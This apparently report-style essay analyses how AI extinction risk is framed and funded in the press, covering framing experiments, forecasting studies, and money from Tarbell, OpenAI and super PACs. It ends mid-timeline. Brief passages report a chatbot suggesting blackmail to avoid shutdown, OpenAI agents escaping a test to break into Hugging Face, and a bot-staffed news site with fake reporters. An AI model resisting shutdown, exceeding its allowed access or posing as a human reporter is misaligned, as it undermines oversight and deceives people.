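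One issue was whether a city should limit its growth. The strong argument for limits was that they preserve open space, and the strong argument against was that they make housing more expensive. The weak arguments were about community spirit and whether voters knew enough to decide. Chong and Druckman randomly assigned people to read different combinations of these arguments, sometimes with the same frame repeated.

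When people read both strong frames, the two roughly cancelled out. When they read a strong frame and a weak one, the strong one had more influence, even if they had read the weak one twice. Sometimes a weak frame pushed people towards the other side. These results suggest that quality matters more than repetition, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about manipulation. They also suggest that being first brings little advantage if an equally good reply appears alongside.

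Replies often come later, however. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported two further experiments, one on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, and one on urban growth again. Some people read opposing messages in one sitting, while others read them days or weeks apart. Chong and Druckman also asked one group how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, so that these people formed an opinion as they read. They gave another group a task about the style of the wording, which did not require an opinion.

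| When people met the opposing frames | How they read them | Which frame had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Either way | Neither, because they cancelled out |
| Days or weeks apart | Without forming a firm opinion | The latest |
| Days or weeks apart | Forming an opinion as they read | The first |

Memory is the likely explanation. People who had formed an opinion kept it after they forgot the details, and judged the second message by it. The others relied only on what they could remember, which was mostly the latest message. Chong and Druckman think most people read political news in this second way.

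Although the first frame faded for most people, which seems to contradict Hall, the experiments did not directly test his claim about who chooses the question. The researchers chose the question, "Do you support the Patriot Act?", and it stayed the same whatever people read. The experiments also guaranteed that everybody would receive the second message, which no newspaper can do.

The exception in the last row of the table may matter most for politics. Congressional staff, donors and specialist reporters have to form opinions about AI for their work. If the finding applies to them, the first person to brief them has a lasting advantage. A campaign aimed at the general public would do better to keep sending messages, because the effect of last month's has probably worn off.

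### "Show that it will kill us" or "show that it is safe"

The two sides compete more directly for the starting point when they fight over the burden of proof. Sceptics ask for evidence that AI will kill everyone, while campaigners ask companies to show that it won't. Both demands sound reasonable, but nobody can fully meet either, because extinction can't be demonstrated in advance and no test can rule out every way a future system might go wrong. Whichever side the audience expects to provide the proof will therefore probably lose the argument.

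In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the risk. He reasons that the burden depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people because convicting an innocent one is worse. Wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could lead to everyone's death, so Price thinks even a small chance of that deserves serious attention.

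To show how small the acceptable risk from AI should be, Price compares the space shuttle with commercial aviation. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, though its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. He criticises the editors of Nature for their 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday, arguing that they could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with anything like that certainty. Price is not neutral, since he helped to found the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but a sceptic could accept his rule about mistakes and still reject his view of AI.

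The rule supports taking the danger seriously but does not support a ban, which is less than campaigners might like. It also applies to mistakes in the other direction. Someone who thinks losing an AI race to China would be a catastrophe can demand proof that slowing down is safe, and someone who expects AI to cure cancer can count the deaths a pause would cause. Deciding which mistake is worse requires a view of how likely each one is, and the sides disagree about those likelihoods.

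Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If the stakes are high enough, a tiny probability seems to justify almost any demand, so anyone can win an argument by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Many experts do give such estimates, but a sceptic who distrusts them has no reason to accept the reply. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) proposes a stricter test. Before a remote danger influences a decision, people should be able to state a definite minimum for its probability, and should look for other possibilities with equally high stakes.

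The same paper describes how the burden of proof in physics has shifted. Scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once argued that an experiment was safe enough because any risk of catastrophe was provably small, or at worst comparable to natural risks of extinction. According to the paper, this argument would probably meet much stronger resistance today, thanks to research centres in Cambridge and Oxford and their partners. The burden of proof is a convention, and people working on existential risk have had some success in changing it.

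Sceptics can appeal to history, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity. A reader made this case in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of a study that brought sceptics and worried experts together. The reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why this time will be different, and that the explanation is bound to be long. Another reader answered that needing a long explanation does not help the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

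Koçak and colleagues found a small difference of this kind on the Lex Fridman podcast. Across all the topics they examined, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. If so, pessimists on that podcast started with the burden of proof.

### The same evidence from different starting points

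Simple arithmetic shows how much the starting point can matter. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk. Suppose one reader initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. A laboratory then publishes a finding that is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as it is if AI is safe.

The calculation is easiest in odds. An estimate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The finding multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4 percent. An estimate of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, which the finding raises to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Both readers have responded correctly to the same evidence, but one now thinks disaster is unlikely and the other expects it.

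| Starting estimate | After one such finding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

A single finding could move the first reader from 1 percent to 50 percent only if it were 99 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The artificial experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are hardly that strong. Several weaker findings could together have the same effect, as the table shows, but only if they are independent. Three shutdown tests with the same design flaw would provide little more evidence than one.

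The arithmetic explains why a campaign might focus on first impressions. Persuading someone to start at 10 percent instead of 1 percent has the same effect as a finding that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and a memorable story may do this with less effort than laboratory research. A company that gets people to start at 1 percent can concede that several worrying findings are correct and still keep most of its audience on its side.

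Real readers don't multiply odds, and they often disagree about how strong a finding is. Someone who starts at 1 percent may suspect the engineers designed the test badly, while someone who starts at 50 percent sees the result as expected. The second reader then gives the finding more weight, and the two end up further apart than the table suggests. Strong evidence would eventually bring them together, but until it exists, most of their difference will come from where they started.

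### Why it often pays not to reply

A good reply may never reach the people who read the original story. Wenger and Dailey (2014), in *Crime Beat*, found that 65 percent of crime and justice stories in the American newspapers they studied cited only one source. The primary definition was the only one in those stories. AI stories probably quote more people than reports of local burglaries do, but a rebuttal published a week later still has to interest an editor who has moved on to other stories.

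Replying can also concede a premise. When a company says that its model is not conscious and therefore cannot want to harm anyone, it implies that a conscious model would be dangerous and an unconscious one would not. Campaigners reject both ideas, but if they reply, a reporter might take the exchange as a debate about consciousness. Refusing to answer avoids this but risks looking evasive.

Reporters' need for brief positions also makes the argument itself harder to cover. "AI could kill everyone" and "this is marketing" fit in a headline. "The probability depends on whether capable systems tend to acquire goals that their developers did not intend" is closer to what the experts disagree about, but it is too long. Explaining the reasoning also gives reporters more to cut and opponents more to attack. The 2023 extinction statement, which gave no reasons, got more coverage than most papers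 that give them.

Some campaigners have responded by producing news themselves. In May 2026 Howe and his colleagues launched AI StopWatch, a news site for people outside the field that publishes several items a day. Howe complains that ordinary coverage jumps between incompatible assumptions, such as that AI is about to take every job or that it is a useless fraud, sometimes in the same publication on the same day. AI StopWatch instead works from a single assumption, stated openly in its motto, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". Every story takes the risk of extinction for granted, so subscribers won't have to hear the case for it again.

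### What happens when the sides do engage?

If the starting point matters that much, two groups with different starting points should still disagree after a long, serious discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that test in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

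| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their forecasts. Raising the median sceptic's forecast to the worried group's original 25 percent would have required evidence more than 300 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not.

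Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, with both groups giving a median chance of about 90 percent that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

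The institute traced much of the disagreement to general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Both observations are true of the past, so neither group could refute the other's, and they argued about which one applies to AI.

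Their choice of precedent also affected which outcome they thought needed explaining. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the worried group's first point was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics had left that point out when they summarised the worried group's view. A sceptic sees extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely events. Suppose the chain has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance, so that extinction has a 33 percent chance. If survival instead needs five such steps, survival has a 33 percent chance and extinction has 67. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree on how difficult each step is and still disagree about the result.

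Evidence still mattered somewhat. The participants looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, and the worried group said that years without one would reassure them. But the institute expected one of the most informative questions to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. For both groups, another informative sign was whether their own peers changed their minds.

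Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, even though their median was low. They had reason to, since a 0.1 percent chance is 10,000 times the limit that Price borrowed from aviation. They also gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, close to the worried group's 40 percent. A reporter could use the same data for a story about experts who dismiss the danger or one about sceptics who are alarmed by it.

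The group had only 22 people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped to find the worried participants. The forecasts are from the spring of 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Still, few newspaper readers will ever spend 31 hours on the question, let alone 80, so the press is much less likely to bring the sides together than the institute was.

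Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute mostly to forecasts and causes, without bringing anyone together in person. They also found that 76 percent of the conclusions they analysed relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Guests said nearly all of their forecasts aloud but left about a third of their causal claims unsaid, which makes those claims hard for an opponent to rebut. A language model inferred the missing premises by assuming each speaker was coherent, so it may have invented some of them.

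The podcast study also shows that the dispute over extinction is a real disagreement and not only a contest between labels. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction, the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of cases. The figure was 26 percent for AI's effect on relationships and 37 percent for its effect on jobs, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

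People who have not yet taken a side are easier to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

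| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Prior knowledge made no clear difference to people's estimates before the event, but it greatly affected how much those estimates changed. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, while the self-described "experts" hardly changed. Two people account for the whole fall among the experts, so it may mean nothing.

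The audience was not typical, since the median estimate was already about 50 percent before Soares spoke, and anyone who goes to hear a talk with that title is probably interested in the idea. About half of those present are missing from the comparison, no control group heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an author argue for the idea. Kestin and Soares did not ask again a month later, so the newcomers may have returned to their earlier views, as most of Chong and Druckman's participants did. But if the pattern is real, an hour with newcomers changed more minds than eight weeks with committed opponents, which gives both sides a reason to spend their money on people who have not heard the argument yet.

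## Who pays to shape what the public hears about AI risk?

Both sides spend millions of dollars to reach people who are undecided about AI. Donors who fear extinction pay reporters' salaries and sponsor YouTube videos. AI companies and their investors pay for newsroom software, election advertising and videos about the threat from China. Published records and the funders' own statements confirm most of these payments. There is far less evidence that the money changed what any news outlet published, although each side accuses the other of buying coverage.

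### How the Tarbell Center pays for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit founded in 2022, recruits reporters, trains them and pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows take a three-month course on AI and journalism, then spend nine months as full-time reporters at a host such as CBS News or TIME. Salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000. Both Tarbell and the newsrooms interview candidates.

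A newsroom that hosts a Tarbell fellow gets a reporter whose salary someone else pays, which is attractive in a shrinking industry. NBC News took on a fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or about 0.6 percent. All three also fund efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

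Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's executive director, says two firewalls protect the journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that one separates donors from the center's work and the other the center from the newsrooms. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

If the firewalls work as Crosson describes, nobody at Tarbell or Coefficient Giving tells a fellow what to write. But Tarbell still makes several choices before a fellow starts work, including whom to accept and what to teach them. A donor who wants more coverage of AI can get it by paying someone to cover AI full-time, without editing any articles. Fellows may also hope for further funding. Tarbell tells potential donors that it has paid for some alumni to stay at their host newsrooms for another 12 months.

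The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. It did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write about these subjects, so the review can't show that the fellowship made a difference. Many of the articles it listed were about deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots or data centres' energy use, which are the present harms that extinction warnings supposedly push out of the news. The Examiner argued that negative headlines about AI often fit the concerns of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, better than positive ones do. By that reasoning, most critical articles about AI would count as evidence of influence, regardless of who paid for them.

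In October 2026 Tarbell moved from paying individuals to paying whole teams. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported the new fund, which will give out $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first grants as $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a politics team at the American public broadcaster NPR. Tarbell's earlier reporting grants had never exceeded $20,000. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with the center before and that the center had not interfered.

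Tarbell has published a list of subjects it wants to fund, including investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, AI in China, jobs, and the technology's "transformative potential". This is a modest form of agenda-setting, because the list affects which stories a newsroom can afford but recipients make their own editorial decisions.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the article's author, not about the reporting itself. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in the story, helps to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

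OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson called it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He said Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because readers would want to know that a group in the story had indirectly contributed to the reporter's pay. The institute provided only a small share of Tarbell's budget, which makes it less likely that the money affected the story, but the connection was still worth mentioning. OpenAI also had some reason to be suspicious of the larger donors, because Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested in its rival Anthropic. None of this makes the article wrong, since the funding of the reporter's salary has no bearing on whether OpenAI made legal threats against its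 critics.

Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters from an organisation with a point of view on one of the world's biggest stories. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a media ethics specialist for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

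### The accusation against TIME

TIME's cover story of September 2026, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), drew a similar accusation. The story was about alarm inside the AI industry after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* credits it to Billy Perrigo, Harry Booth and Naomi Nix. On the day TIME published the story, Jordan Schachtel, a commentator on X, wrote that Tarbell funded two of the three and that TIME had not disclosed it. Townhall, a conservative American website, repeated the charge and named the two as Booth and Perrigo.

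Schachtel wrote that Tarbell "funded" the reporters, while Townhall called them "affiliated" with it. Neither gave dates or amounts, and Townhall's article contains no reply from TIME or Tarbell. The dates matter because a fellowship that ended years ago is a much weaker connection than a salary Tarbell was paying that month. If Tarbell was paying either reporter at the time, TIME should have said so, as Tarbell itself asks its partners to do. Tani had reported nine months earlier that TIME had employed four Tarbell fellows, so their general relationship was already public.

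Schachtel also claimed that Moskovitz controls Tarbell and that Tarbell pays reporters to insert "doomer stories" into prominent outlets. Manifund's records show that Moskovitz's foundation supplies most of Tarbell's money, which gives the foundation obvious leverage. They don't show that anyone used it, or that anyone at Tarbell saw the TIME story before publication. Townhall conceded that the funding does not necessarily make the concerns about AI unfounded. It also raised similar suspicions about Coxon.

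One X user, quoted in Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online*, found TIME's article so one-sided that it seemed "almost like someone paid for it to be that way". But a magazine has its own reasons to put AI on the cover. Two weeks earlier, Jacobs and Altman (2026), in *Growing TIME’s AI Coverage*, had told staff about plans for a daily AI newsletter and a conference for AI leaders in Washington. (The second author is Alex Altman, a TIME editor, not OpenAI's chief executive.) They also praised the previous month's cover story, which relied on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI. Within three weeks, TIME ran one cover made with OpenAI's cooperation and another about the danger from companies like OpenAI, and the magazine stood to gain readers from both.

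Two months later, Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* accused Tarbell of running a campaign against the chipmaker Nvidia. The partisan newsletter pointed out that four fellows at four outlets had published articles about Nvidia on the same day. The day before, the editor of Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, had called for the company's chief executive to resign. The newsletter's evidence of coordination was the timing. But Tarbell had 24 fellows covering AI, and Nvidia was that week's big AI story. If each fellow had a one in six chance of writing about it on a given day, four articles would be expected.

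### What AI companies pay newsrooms

AI companies also give newsrooms money, OpenAI most openly. In 2023, it committed $5 million and up to $5 million in software credits to a charity that funds local reporting, according to its *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports a second commitment of $5 million and $3 million in credits. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a programme for big-city newspapers.

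| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and ten others | Tarbell Center | About $26 million since 2022 | Reporters who cover AI |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $10 million, plus up to $8 million in credits | AI tools for local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute | $10 million | AI projects and engineers at city newspapers |
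| Humanity AI, a group of foundations | Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and support for reporters who cover AI |

OpenAI and Tarbell's donors give similar sums, but OpenAI's money mostly pays for software, engineers and training, which newsrooms use to search archives, translate articles or sell subscriptions. OpenAI has less direct influence over AI coverage than Tarbell does, because it doesn't choose who reports on AI. But newsrooms that fall out with OpenAI could lose its support.

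Tom Rubin, who handles OpenAI's deals with publishers, told Axios that the partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". OpenAI (2026) describes more recent efforts, including over 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for two journalism schools and training sessions at journalists' conferences. Using ChatGPT every day may lead a reporter to see AI as an ordinary tool, even if nobody at OpenAI asks for a favourable article, but it could just as easily make the reporter more aware of its mistakes.

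OpenAI also pays publishers for access to their articles. Axios disclosed in its own report that it has such a deal, and that OpenAI has helped it expand into several cities. It added that it "has editorial independence", the same assurance Tarbell gives about its fellows. But The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI over copyright, so they have a financial interest in the dispute too.

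A single article can involve several of these interests. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report republished by the Philadelphia Inquirer, covers campaigners who warn of extinction, many of them critics of OpenAI. It discloses the Post's content partnership with OpenAI, but not the support the Inquirer receives from OpenAI through the Lenfest programme.

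Reporters who would rather investigate present harms also have a funder. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced support of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists. In the same announcement, the center made the distraction claim, accusing Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a $500,000 grant to the center. Critics who suspect Tarbell's fellows of sharing their funder's opinions should apply the same test to the Pulitzer Center's fellows, who may well do excellent work.

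### Election money and the case for not mentioning AI

Much larger sums go into American elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. The best-known super PAC in AI, Leading the Future, supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 congressional elections.

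The super PAC Public First hoped to raise $50 million for candidates who favour stricter AI oversight, and Anthropic promised it $20 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million by late September. That figure includes Anthropic's money, so not all of it went to opposing regulation.

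Leading the Future decided early that its advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant leaving AI out. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same tactic in 2024. Because winning candidates would know who paid for the advertisements, while voters would learn nothing about AI from them, the money probably affects what politicians say about AI more than what voters think of it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said the group wants rules that protect consumers without surrendering America's lead to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

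Public First Action, the sister organisation of Public First, also adapts its message to its audience. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes its attempt to win Republicans over to AI safeguards in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by October the industry's super PACs had changed tactics in response to hostility from both parties. If so, spending on this scale had not made the industry popular.

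The super PAC Leading the Future set up a non-profit, Build American AI, to argue about AI directly. The non-profit does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. The super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, promised to promote AI's benefits and to "expose and challenge" misinformation from ideological groups.

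Build American AI later announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* calculated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to join, or about a dollar per sign-up. The advertisements urged people to help the country "beat China". Neither Build American AI nor its parent answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

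Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* page. Transformer therefore had safety donors of its own when it exposed a group funded by industry. But anyone can check the advertising data, and Transformer also criticised its own donors' side. It noted that Public First Action claims to fight "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

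### Influencers with a script

Build American AI also paid influencers, according to a 2026 WIRED investigation. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of WIRED's findings, describes a campaign in two stages. First, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million Instagram followers on 1 April that the country should invest in its own technology. Her post was labelled as advertising but did not initially name the sponsor. A line about her partnership with Build American AI was added later.

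The second stage was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video and suggested what to say. In the sample script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and worries that China could get their children's personal data and take American jobs. WIRED's sources included an employee of one of the agencies and several influencers who had received offers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also covered the campaign.

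OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose executives the super PAC lists among its supporters, also denied funding either group. Brockman can spend his own money as OpenAI's president, so his donations don't contradict the company's denial. But the denial gives voters little evidence about whether he and OpenAI want different things.

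### The news site with no reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, received an interview request from "Michael Chen" of the website The Wire by Acutus. Calvin thought something was wrong and passed the request to Tyler Johnston, who investigates AI companies for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software.

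Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of them as wholly or partly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found the site's editing tools in its public code, including a button marked "Generate Story Draft". An article's review typically took 44 seconds from when someone began approving the software's corrections. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says Chen had contacted the group in February for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

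The headline of Johnston's article also says that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | AI detector and the site's own code | Strong |
| Novus, a Republican public relations firm, was behind the site | Its president promoted Acutus articles, and they favoured his clients | Suggestive |
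| Novus worked for the consulting firm Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | Strong |
| Targeted Victory has ties to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Strong |
| Leading the Future paid for Acutus | No payment or contract has come to light | Unproven |

Only about 14 of the 94 articles on Acutus were about AI. Others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates, which suggests that the site served many of the PR firm's clients. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, which then stopped publishing. The site had almost no readers. A reader of Johnston's article suggested that Johnston's own publication should also disclose its funding.

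### Creators who warn about extinction

Campaigners against superintelligence also pay online video creators, mostly openly. The videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told the Washington Post that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that creators were the way to close it.

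The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs and videos about catastrophe both counted towards the quota. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes videos mainly about work.

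Creators do not always share their sponsors' views. ControlAI paid to set the subject of one episode and reach the audience of Hank Green, the host behind *SciShow*. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions. Viewing figures do not measure how many people agreed with what they saw.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety and spoke at a Frame event, drew a much larger audience to one video after changing a word in its title. The video, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, initially flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep inside Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. His channel has just over 300,000 subscribers.

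The new title had some basis in the paper, just as all three openings of the invented shutdown test had some basis in the laboratory's report, but it made an artificial experiment sound like a crime. Weiss-Blatt (2026) argues in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that even the blackmail version misleads people, because Anthropic's researchers had pressured the model and tried hundreds of prompts to get the result. Spartz's story shows what creators learn from their viewing figures, but it doesn't prove that the word caused the video's success, since YouTube might have promoted it for other reasons. Nothing in his account suggests that a donor asked for the change, and he had an obvious reason to make it himself.

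Weiss-Blatt also points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. That stated purpose is good evidence that a major funder wanted campaigners to sound more alike. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, makes the closing appeal in the documentary *The AI Doc*, but Weiss-Blatt presents no evidence that the grant paid for the film or gave the institute any control over it.

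Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Post that money for the opposing camps had polarised policymakers. In her view, this has drawn attention away from the technology's effects on civil rights.

### What would show that money changed coverage?

The influencer campaign is the most direct evidence of control, because agencies offered influencers both money and wording. The Frame Fellowship set a quota for content on the subject but did not supply a script. The evidence so far on the newsroom grants, from Tarbell or from OpenAI, shows who paid, whom they paid and what for. Proving control would require further evidence, such as a contract with conditions on content, an email asking for a change, or an editor's testimony that a funder had interfered.

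Money could also affect coverage without any interference. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare newsrooms that received a fellow with similar ones that wanted a fellow but did not get one. If, hypothetically, 6 percent of AI articles in both groups mentioned extinction at first, researchers would compare the two groups' percentages again a year later.

| Newsrooms | Before | A year later | Change |
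|---|---|---|---|
| Received a fellow | 6% | 12% | +6 points |
| Wanted one but did not get one | 6% | 10% | +4 points |

The second row suggests that events caused most of the rise in extinction coverage and that the Tarbell fellows added about two points, though the first row alone would make it look as if Tarbell had doubled the coverage. Those two points may not reflect bias, because a specialist who reads research papers will find stories that a general reporter misses. To check for bias, the researchers would need coders who didn't know who had funded the articles to record how each article's writer defined the problem and assigned blame.

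The same method would work for OpenAI's grants. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Researchers could compare how newspapers with and without OpenAI funding covered the incident. The comparison would still miss any story that an editor dropped to avoid offending a funder. Only a newsroom's records of rejected ideas could reveal those stories, and newsrooms rarely share them.

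## What happened when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. About a week later, his announcement had more than 170 million views on X, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and the celebrity news site TMZ had asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Much of the argument that followed was about what kind of story this was, and some participants hardly discussed whether Coxon was right.

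### The first week

*Follow the Power*, a hostile article in Amuse on X, gives the most exact times for the first evening, in US Eastern time. Amuse on X is the partisan newsletter that later attacked Tarbell over Nvidia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7:46 p.m. | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive interview with Coxon |
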